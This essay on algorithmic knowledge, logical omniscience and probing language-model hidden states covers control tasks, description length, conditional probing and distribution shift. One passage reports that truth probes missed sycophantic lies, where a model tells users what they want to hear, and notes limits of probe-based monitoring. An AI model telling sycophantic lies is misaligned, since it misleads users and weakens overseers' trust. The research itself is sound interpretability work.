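Logicians call the deals possible worlds, and say that an agent knows a fact if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) defines that information as the agent's local state, which records what the agent has observed so far. The agent cannot distinguish two worlds if its local state is the same in both. It has implicit knowledge of a fact φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world it cannot distinguish from the actual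 one. In Shannon's terms, an agent implicitly knows the value of Y when the entropy of Y given the agent's information is zero.

Ann also knows that 7 + 5 = 12, because it is true in every possible world. But by the same reasoning she knows the trillionth digit of pi, the factors of every number anyone shows her, and every other mathematical truth. She also knows all the consequences of what she knows, because anything that follows from a fact is true in every world where the fact is true. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

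The definition does little harm when an engineer uses it to analyze a system from outside, but its limits matter when the agent has to act. Halpern and Moses had used implicit knowledge to study networks of computers, and Halpern and colleagues give an example from that work. Computer A keeps sending a message to B until it knows that B has received it. Then A hears from a third computer, C, something that C could have sent only if B already had the message. A now implicitly knows that the message arrived, but it would usually keep sending until B's acknowledgement came, because its program checks only for that.

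Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that a natural repair for logical omniscience, giving agents only the obvious consequences of what they believe, fails for an agent with a single set of degrees of confidence. Suppose a reasoner is always at least as confident of an obvious consequence as of the sentence it follows from. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, and confidence cannot fall at any of them. So the reasoner must be at least as confident of the theorem as of the axioms, however hard the proof is to find.

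Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four other repairs. A logician can list the sentences an agent knows, or require the agent to be aware of a sentence before knowing it. The logician can also let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail, or have it compute its knowledge with an algorithm. All four can represent an agent that knows any finite list of sentences, as long as the agent is allowed to treat no ordinary world as possible. That flexibility explains nothing by itself, and of the four repairs only the algorithm accounts for where the list comes from.

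### An algorithm in the local state

Halpern and colleagues divide the agent's local state into data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A. To find out whether the agent knows φ, run A on φ and ℓ. The algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from φ being false. "?" means that the algorithm can't work out whether the agent knows φ. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xφ, only when the answer is "Yes":

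Xφ holds if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state, because the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough for the agent to know the answer. For any question about what the agent knows, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" is correct. The agent could run either program, but it has no way to tell which one to use.

Two agents with the same data can therefore know different things. If two people receive an encrypted message and only one has the key, both know its contents implicitly, but only the one with the key knows them explicitly. An analyst can count the key as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, and Halpern and colleagues let the choice depend on the application. The sender worries about the algorithm of the person without the key, since the sender already knows what data that person has.

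Algorithmic knowledge does not imply logical omniscience. An agent may explicitly know φ, and explicitly know that φ implies ψ, without explicitly knowing ψ. But as Pucella points out in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, the definition has no interesting logical laws until someone restricts the algorithms. Pucella lets an agent derive facts only by fixed rules, which then determine the laws of its knowledge. One example is the set of rules Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao wrote in 1983 for an eavesdropper that can take messages apart and decrypt with a known key, but cannot break a cipher. Suppose it intercepts an encrypted message, an encrypted copy of the key that decrypts the message, and the key that decrypts that copy. It can then derive the message in a few steps, but it could not do so without the last key.

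Nor does the definition require the answers to be right. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if, in every world and for every φ,

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes" implies Kφ

A(φ, ℓ) = "No" implies not Kφ

If an agent's algorithm is sound, whatever the agent explicitly knows is true. Without soundness, a "Yes" expresses only a belief. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless, and completeness excludes it by requiring that an algorithm never output "?". When an algorithm is both sound and complete, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide.

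### Factoring 8,633

Suppose an agent sees a number and has to say, for each candidate prime, whether it is the number's smallest prime factor. The agent's algorithm divides the number by each of the 15 primes below 50, in order. If any of them divides it exactly, the algorithm outputs "Yes" for the first that does and "No" for every other candidate. If none does, it outputs "No" for the candidates below 50 and "?" for the rest.

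The agent sees 8,633, which is 89 × 97. This number is part of its local data, so it is the same in every world the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Its smallest prime factor is 89 in all of them, so the agent implicitly knows this fact. But none of the algorithm's 15 divisions finds a factor, and when someone proposes 89 it outputs "?". The algorithm is sound, since its definite answers are always right, but it is not complete, since it can output "?" even when the agent implicitly knows the answer.

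The agent would reach 89 after nine more divisions. Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds and require the algorithm to finish within one, so they spread a longer computation over successive local states. If the agent tries 53, 59 and so on in later rounds and records the results, it ends up explicitly knowing the factor without observing anything new.

A different algorithm would give the agent different knowledge. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so an agent that can compute this remainder explicitly knows that 8,633 is not prime. It also knows that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, but it can't name such a factor of 8,633.

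Soundness also depends on which worlds the analyst includes. If the algorithm output 89 whenever its 15 divisions failed, this guess would be sound as long as 8,633 were the only number without a small factor that the agent could ever see. It would no longer be sound if the agent could also see 9,409, which is 97 × 97.

### Some algorithm, or the agent's own

Moses had earlier proposed a definition that does not refer to the agent's own algorithm. He published it in *Resource-Bounded Knowledge* (1988), after Fischer and Zuck had discussed it in *Relative Knowledge and Belief* (1987). As they describe it, the agent must implicitly know the fact, and some efficient algorithm must be able to decide, from the agent's local state, whether the agent implicitly knows it.

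The two definitions give different results for 8,633. If the agent sees only four-digit numbers, dividing by the 25 primes below 100 always finds the smallest factor or shows that the number is prime. This procedure is quick, so by Moses's definition the agent knows the factor, even though its own algorithm outputs "?".

Moses's definition excludes the program that always outputs "Yes", because a single algorithm has to be right in every local state, but it allows a program with the answer to one hard problem built in. As with V-information, an eavesdropper would count as knowing the messages merely because a program containing the opponent's fixed RSA key exists.

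Fischer and Zuck objected that the definition was too strict for cryptography. If n is the product of two large primes, finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder y on division by n is believed to be as hard as factoring n. But someone can choose a number s first and calculate y from it. For example, if n is 8,633 (in practice it would be much larger), choosing s = 1,234 gives y = 3,348. This person knows a square root of 3,348 modulo n because they started from it, but they still have no method for finding square roots of other values of y.

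Fischer and Zuck therefore define knowledge relative to a machine M. Given the agent's local state, M must output a correct value or "?", and the agent knows the value relative to M in the states where M outputs one. Here M can look up the saved s, square it, and output s if the result matches y. Under this definition, an agent can have knowledge in one case that it lacks in most others.

Cryptographers also needed to say what a machine knows when nobody can inspect its program. They count a machine as knowing a secret if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can recover the secret by running the machine. In one standard protocol, the secret is s, a square root of y modulo a fixed number n. The machine picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r² after division by n. A verifier then randomly asks for either r or the remainder of r × s. Neither answer alone reveals s.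 A machine that passes noticeably more than half the time must often be able to answer both questions for the same r. The extractor asks one question, rewinds the machine to just before that question, and asks the other. It then divides the answer for r × s by r, modulo n, to get a square root of y. The same extractor has to work for every secret, so it can't have one built in.

### Two descriptions of a prime

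In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks why nobody could beat the record by announcing "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That description also picks out exactly one number, and a program can be written that is sure to find it, because there is always a prime between any number above 1 and its double.

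Aaronson answers that a known algorithm turns the first description into digits in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, while nobody knew a provably efficient algorithm for the second. So whether a prime counts as known depends on what mathematicians have proved about algorithms. Under Cramér's conjecture, the gap between neighboring primes of n digits is never more than about n². If someone proved it, a short search would be certain to find the next prime after a known one, and that prime would count as known too.

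Aaronson takes up a similar point that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made with small numbers. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but cannot quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so anyone who treats knowledge as a set of known facts has to decide whether these people know that content.

Aaronson thinks that knowing how to answer a family of questions is more basic than knowing that a particular answer is right, so it is a mistake to start from single facts. Someone who asks "Do you know Spanish?" wants to know whether you can handle an unlimited range of sentences in a reasonable time. A four-year-old can't tell you that addition is commutative, but doesn't expect reordering a stack of books to make it taller. A person can know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor, which accounts for the difference between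 Stalnaker's two questions.

But Aaronson points out that omniscience might come back in another way. If you know how to compute f and g efficiently, you presumably also know how to compute f + g. After enough steps like that, you would seem to know how to compute everything.

In 1965, Alan Cobham listed a few simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and a few ways to build new ones, such as using one function's output as another's input or repeating a function a limited number of times. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. So if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, an agent can know how to do everything that follows from its know-how by Cobham's rules and still not know how to factor.

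Aaronson admits three difficulties with this solution. One is that an agent that already knows how to compute every such function seems to have no algorithms left to learn. Aaronson replies that the agent may have the ability without knowing it, for instance because it has an algorithm but doesn't realize what the algorithm computes. Part of the problem then becomes how to account for knowledge about algorithms.

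It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. Take the question of whether 432,150 is composite. Testing large numbers for factors is hard for people, but testing large numbers that end in 0 is trivial. Aaronson suggests that you know the answer if the question belongs to some family for which you have a fast algorithm, and you recognize that it does.

Polynomial time is defined for inputs of unlimited length, which still leaves a difficulty with problems of fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so Cobham's rules don't explain why a player who knows the rules of chess can't play perfectly. Aaronson gives the usual defense, that asymptotic results have mostly been a good guide to what is hard in practice. The difficulty seems more serious for a trained network, which accepts inputs only up to a fixed length. Aaronson thinks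 complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience only in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

### Information for a purpose

How easily an agent can produce even a single fact depends on the question. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

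Elga and Rayo propose describing an agent by a table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a situation in which the agent has to choose what to do, with the information immediately available to the agent there. Jack's table has the apartment number in the row for questions that give him the name, and nothing useful in the row for questions that give him the number. A phone book has the same limitation, since it holds the same listings as a directory sorted by number but is nearly useless for finding whose number you have.

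The conditions can concern actions as well as questions. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who could not say how a slot was tilted or turn a card in her hand to match it, but put the card into the slot at the right angle without hesitation. Information about the angle was available to her for inserting the card but not for the other two tasks.

Deciding how finely to divide the conditions takes judgment. A table with a separate row for every possible question would just list what the agent does without explaining it, while one with too few rows would miss cases like Jack's. Elga and Rayo want the coarsest division that still accounts for most of the agent's behavior. They think we should ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behavior that people ordinarily associate with having it. Being able to access the information under one condition is not sufficient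 by itself.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that these are failures of access rather than ignorance. A chess player who walks into a checkmate two moves away already knew how every piece could move, and an explanation of the mistake would give the player no new information. Schwarz finds it hard to say what impossible situation such a player could have had in mind. But dividing the mind into separate stores of information also seems to Schwarz a crude simplification. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts and fail only when there are seven or eight. A good model would have to describe how the agent retrieves information and converts it into a usable form, and Schwarz isn't sure that any simple model can.

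### From agents to probes

The language model in the earlier example answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, while a probe on a middle layer ranked Canberra higher. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, the hidden state at that layer is the model's local data, and the later layers and the final step that picks a token are its algorithm. That algorithm does not output "Yes" for Canberra. The probe is a different algorithm run on the same data.

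| | Whose algorithm | One or many | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's | One, fixed by the local state | If sound, every "Yes" is true in all worlds the agent can't rule out |
| Moses's definition | Nobody's in particular | Any in the efficient class | Right in every local state |
| V-information | The observer's | The best in the family V | Lowest average loss |
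| Trained probe | The observer's | One, which training selects from a family | Average accuracy on new examples; a "Yes" is evidence |

A single wrong "Yes" makes an algorithm unsound, so a probe that is right 90% of the time is not sound. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) treat a "Yes" from such an algorithm as evidence for the fact. They point out that a fact that was improbable to begin with can remain improbable even after a "Yes" from a very reliable algorithm.

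Suppose a probe outputs "Yes" for 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones. If half the statements are true, 90% of its "Yes" answers are right. But if a researcher runs it on 100 candidate answers to each question, only one of them correct, it will output "Yes" for about 11 wrong answers for every right one, so only about 8% of its "Yes" answers will be right. The 90% and 10% are also averages over the statements the researcher tested, and the probe may fail on other statements, just as the guess of 89 fails on 9,409.

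The comparison fails because algorithmic knowledge depends on an algorithm in the agent's own local state, and the probe is not in the network's local state. Reading a network's hidden states is also not an elicitation condition in Elga and Rayo's sense, because the network has nothing to choose or answer at that point. Giving an eavesdropper the key to an intercepted message lets them read it from then on, but doesn't show that they could read it before. Similarly, a network with a probe attached is a new system with a new algorithm, and the explicit knowledge belongs to that system or to the researcher who runs it. For the network alone, the probe supports a claim closer to Moses's, that some algorithm in a limited class can usually recover the fact from the network's local data.

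## What does a successful probe show about a network?

When a probe recovers a fact from a network's hidden states, another algorithm could often recover the same fact from the network's input. We therefore learn little about the network from the probe's success unless the network did some of the computation needed to recover the fact. Researchers who probed language models around 2020 disagreed about how to measure the network's contribution, and even about whether it made sense to try.

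### A probing experiment

Much of the early research used part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The task depends partly on context, since "record" is a noun in "a world record" and a verb in "record the song". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

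1. They took about 40,000 sentences in which every word already had one of 45 tags.
2. They ran ELMo on the sentences, without changing its weights, and saved the hidden state at one layer for each word.
3. They chose a probe family, such as all linear classifiers, which here are logistic regressions with one score for each tag.
4. They trained a probe, which means searching the family for a member with a low loss on the saved hidden states and their tags.
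5. They tested the probe on sentences that they had kept out of the training data.

The linear probe tagged 97.2% of the words correctly. Its average loss on the new sentences estimates the V-entropy of the tag given the hidden state, where V is the family of linear classifiers.

The final test is necessary because a probe with many weights can memorize its training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes 591 probes that ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. On new examples, 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did so at least half the time.

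### The input already has the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe should estimate the mutual information between hidden states and labels. No probe's average loss can be lower than the conditional entropy of the labels given the hidden states, so subtracting the loss from the entropy of the labels, H(Y), gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes, and no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task itself.

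But the data processing inequality implies that a hidden state contains no more information about the tags than the sentence does, and exactly as much if different sentences always produce different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption that different prompts always produce different hidden states, for the usual kind of transformer that predicts the next token. The result holds at the last token with probability one, if the initial weights are random and training takes any finite number of ordinary steps. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding the weights can break the guarantee. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly from the hidden states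 at one layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the state there.

Hewitt and colleagues accepted the inequality but denied that mutual information is what a probe should measure. A system that assigned an arbitrary number to every sentence would have the same mutual information with the tags as BERT, but would be useless for tagging. They treated a probe as an estimate of V-information, which processing can increase. Pimentel and colleagues had already allowed that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, but they thought "ease of extraction" still needed a rigorous definition and mentioned V-information as a possible one.

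### Three boxes

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates the reply with three imaginary boxes. Each takes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The problem is to find values that make the formula true, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

The gold box outputs a string of zeros and ones that solves the formula whenever a solution exists. The "unk" box solves it too, but outputs the words "blep" and "fren" instead of digits. A coin toss when the box was built decided which word stands for 1. The "id" box outputs a different whole number for each formula, with no further pattern.

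An observer with unlimited computing power needs none of these boxes. For those of us with limited computing power, the gold box is useful, the unk box is nearly as useful once we know what its words mean, and the id box doesn't help. Hewitt says that the gold and unk boxes know about the solutions and the id box doesn't, on the principle that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". A neural network is usually like the unk box, and a probe translates its "bleps" and "frens".

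The translation for the unk box takes only one bit to specify, and an observer can usually find it by trying both versions on a solvable formula. A decoder for the id box would need a table of solutions or a way to solve each formula itself. So the case for crediting the unk box depends on how little the decoder has to do.

This is a much weaker notion of knowledge than algorithmic knowledge, which requires the agent's own algorithm to answer "Yes". Hewitt accepts that, by this standard, a book also knows its contents. He sets aside whether the network uses the property, because people often reuse a network's hidden states for other purposes. The principle also needs a baseline, because a property can only become easier to predict relative to predicting it from something else.

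### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of showing what the network had learned. To test for this, they invented control tasks, in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. For example, "record" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag.

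They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer above the input, in percentages and percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

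The larger neural network was hardly better than the linear probe at real tagging, but far better at memorizing. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer may have seemed better at parts of speech only because individual words are easier to identify from it.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that memorize poorly, although learning a language involves memorizing many words. Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity on two syntax tasks in Pythia, a family of open language models. The hidden states contained information about syntax, but probes could identify the word even more easily. Selectivity on these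 tasks still rose steadily over training, which a single negative score would not have shown.

A control is only useful if it matches the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 recent models sorted hidden states into three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy. When the labels were randomly shuffled, accuracy fell to 33%, the rate for guessing. But a probe that only memorized words would also fall to 33%, because labels shuffled one example at a time can't be predicted for new examples. The test can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure memorization as Hewitt and Liang's control does.

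*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better-targeted control. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning than with later ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes still beat the control by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

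### The length of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the probe's work directly, using description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed for the probe that helps to encode the labels.

They calculated it in two ways, which gave similar results. One describes the probe's weights explicitly, but uses few bits for weights that don't need to be precise. The other is prequential coding, which gives a short code if the probe learns from few examples.

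On ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. By the explicit method, the description lengths were 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones, or about 0.09 and 0.49 bits per word. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their description length was still longer, at 267,000 bits against 163,000. Eight of the ten probe designs tested on that layer were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length.

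Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. On a larger set of sentences, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and a probe on a copy with random weights above the input layer scored 95.7%. The description length was 209,000 bits for the trained network and 273,000 bits for the random one.

Unlike V-information, description length penalizes a probe with the answers built in, but the length still depends on the kind of probe and the training method.

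### What the hidden state adds

Another way to discount easy information is to give it to the probe in advance. Hewitt's example is a sentence in which "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline probe receives each word without its context, assigns the word's most common tag, and gets 75% right. A representation could encode a word's tag only when it is not the usual one for that word, and be zero otherwise. A probe on this representation alone gets 25%.

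Subtracting the baseline gives −50 points, which suggests that the representation is worthless. Yet it contains exactly the cases that the baseline gets wrong. A probe that receives both gets 100%, so the representation adds 25 points. Hewitt and colleagues call this method conditional probing. If R is the representation, B the baseline and Y the label, and the measure is loss instead of accuracy, it estimates the conditional V-information:

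I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

The first term is the V-entropy given the baseline B alone, and the second is the V-entropy given both B and the representation. Because of optional ignorance, the difference is never negative. If V contained all functions and B were the whole input, the difference would always be zero, which is Pimentel and colleagues' objection.

In 2021 Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the two ELMo layers, with the input layer as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still scored higher, but half of the gap found by subtraction came from information already in the word itself.

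### Recent models and stronger baselines

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied a similar test to four well-known claims about what language models represent. For each, Garg trained predictors on surface features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words, and called their score the floor. The useful figure is how much of the distance between the floor and the best possible score the probe covers:

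(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One paper claimed that Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Letter sequences in the names alone explained 61% of the variance in world coordinates, but the published probes explained 63–77% of the remaining variance. For places within New York City, letter sequences explained 33% and the probes explained 22% and 36%, so the probes may have found little beyond borough names and street numbers. Other probes, for a user's age, gender, education and social class, scored 94–98%. A classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 92–98%, because the role-played users were written to reveal these traits.

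A claim that probes can detect truth held up better. A word-pattern classifier predicted almost perfectly whether statements comparing two numbers were true, so a probe's success on those statements proves little. But when Garg tested the same classifier on statements about Spanish translations, it was 49% accurate, while the published probes reached 97%.

Label frequencies alone can be a strong baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict which ingredients a model would avoid in its recipes. The model avoided garlic 19% of the time and heavy cream 94% of the time, so guessing from each ingredient's overall rate was right 77.4% of the time. The probes did only modestly better, at some layers and for a minority of the ingredients.

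A probe can also be compared with a baseline that uses the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) predicted errors in answers to cybersecurity questions. Its baseline combined the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and the consistency of the model's answers over repeated attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.004 when the model had to recall catalog identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on the recall task was small partly because there was little room for improvement. For the other model tested, the identifiers in the answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

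### Unfamiliar data

A probe that passes all these controls may still fail on a different kind of text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. On negated versions, probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "France" go together would behave like this, because adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the association. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

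Probes on larger models have similar problems. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Many also worked on other types, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes on medical questions still worked when the style of language changed, but could fail when the questions came from a different exam.

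The information can be present despite these failures. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying did well on all of them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for the correctness of answers often failed on new tasks, while new probes trained on those tasks worked. The relationship between the hidden states and correctness had changed. But someone monitoring a model in use can't always train a new probe, because they won't have labels for every new situation.

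Sometimes a probe explains less because the data contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The variance that a probe explained in one key quantity fell from 64% to 40%. But Garg calculated that the most any observer could explain from the same studies had also fallen, from 82% to 47%. The probe covered about the same share of the distance between the baseline and this maximum as before.

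### Lower bounds and failed probes

If a network knows what a probe can extract, its knowledge seems to grow whenever someone invents a better probe. Hewitt replies that we can either accept that what a network knows depends partly on who is probing it, or say that the better method was always possible, so every probe gives only a lower bound on the network's knowledge.

The lower bound on what can be extracted is valid, apart from sampling error. But Hewitt's principle is about what a network makes *easier* to extract. Measuring that requires subtracting a baseline, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. The result overestimates the network's contribution if training finds a poor probe for the baseline, and underestimates it if training finds a poor probe for the hidden states.

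Pimentel and colleagues encountered this in 2020 when they compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's hidden states determine the word, so in theory they have at least as much information about its tag as fastText's vectors do. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attributed the lower estimates to limited training data. Researchers who claim that a network has made something easier to predict therefore need to put as much effort into the baseline probe as into the network's probe.

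A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. It shows that one training procedure did not find a good decoder in one family. Garg's example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty was 74% accurate, worse than the 80% Garg got from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. But a linear probe for whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent was 99% accurate, so the first probe's poor result did not show that the network fails to keep track of the board.

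The two sets of labels describe the same board. A disc's color is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or, so no linear probe could read the colors well, even though the network held that information in another form.

A probe's failure to find a property is better evidence that the network doesn't represent it if the same procedure, with as much data, finds the property in another network known to represent it. It also matters how much the input reveals about the property. In Garg's noisier studies, even the best possible probe would have explained only 47% of the variance.

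## Which decoders should count when we say what a network knows?

The two linear probes on Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same hidden states. To say what a network knows, we have to decide which decoders to try and how much computation a decoder may do. There are six main candidate sets of decoders, ranging from the model's own outputs to every efficient program. With a narrow set, we can miss information the network holds, while a wide set can lead us to credit the network with knowledge that only the decoder has.

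### Six families

The narrowest choice is to count only the decoder that the model came with. On this view, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia doesn't know the capital. This is close to algorithmic knowledge, in which the algorithm belongs to the agent. It also ensures that a researcher's classifier didn't supply the answer. But it doesn't distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that learned it and doesn't state it.

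Linear probes are the usual alternative, and they do little computing of their own. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trace the argument for them, in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. A network's final step is a linear function followed by a conversion to probabilities, so the earlier layers have to put information into a form that a linear function can use. The argument is strong for the last hidden state but weaker for earlier ones, which feed into nonlinear layers.

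A third option is to allow nonlinear probes but penalize their complexity, as Voita and Titov did with description length. This can find information in any form, and the penalty offsets most of what a probe gains by learning the whole task itself. The result depends on which kind of complexity the researcher penalizes, since a probe with a short description may still be slow to run or hard to find.

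Pimentel and colleagues (2022) propose a fourth family, in which the probe has the same form as the part of the network that receives the hidden states. They tested this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's hidden state draws on the others. Their probe used an attention head's formula, with newly trained weights, to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which shows which word depends on which. They estimated that an English sentence has an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT's best layer and far fewer from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, extracted 23 bits from BERT's best layer.

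This family of decoders arguably best describes what the network could do with its hidden states. But these decoders can use weights that the network doesn't have. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights that BERT's own heads had learned, none of the heads produced anything much like a syntax tree.

The fifth family contains every efficient program. It suits someone who must plan for an attacker with unknown methods, because it already includes any efficient probe that might be invented. The sixth contains only the decoders that a particular person has. A customer can type questions, while a developer can also train probes, train a second language model to read the hidden states, or train the network further. Fischer and Zuck likewise define knowledge relative to a machine. The sixth family gives definite answers to practical questions, but those answers change when the person gets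 better tools.

### The waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers encountered the problem with generous decoders before anyone probed a language model. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost any physical system runs almost any program if "running a program" is defined loosely enough.

Aaronson explains the argument with a waterfall. Suppose its physics takes each of n starting states to a different final state. We can number the starting states from 1 to n, choose any rule that rearranges those numbers, and label each final state with the number the rule assigns to its starting state. Under these labels the waterfall computes the rule, which could be a program for playing chess.

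Aaronson responds by asking how someone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need efficient ways to turn a position into a starting state and to read a good move from the final state. These conversions would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to playing chess, regardless of who is watching it.

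The labels matter as well as the decoder. Factoring is trivial if every number is already written as a product of primes, but then the factoring was done during encoding.

Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If a problem counts as hardest when a polynomial-time program with access to its solutions can solve all the others, then every problem qualifies, because the program can ignore those solutions and solve the others directly. Theorists fixed the definition by weakening the program, for instance by limiting its working memory to about log n bits. Aaronson concludes that two computations are equivalent in a meaningful sense only if the program that translates between them is too weak to solve either problem alone.

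The same applies to a network that receives the question "What is 384 × 202?" A decoder that can multiply can compute the product from any hidden state that preserves the two numbers, and a network with random weights usually preserves them. If every efficient program counts as a decoder, all such networks know the product. We can apply Aaronson's test for the waterfall to the network by giving the decoder the question instead of the hidden state and checking whether it does just as well.

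For stored facts, such as capitals, even a very weak decoder could have the answers built in. The family of decoders therefore also needs a limit on their length, or a test on facts that they could not have included.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

One response to Putnam and Searle was to require more than matching labels. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a system implements a program only if the system's parts affect one another in the same way as the program's parts. Researchers now call a version of this requirement causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes inside the algorithm.

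The text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such texts records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. If we run the algorithm on this text but give the variable the value it has for a text in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

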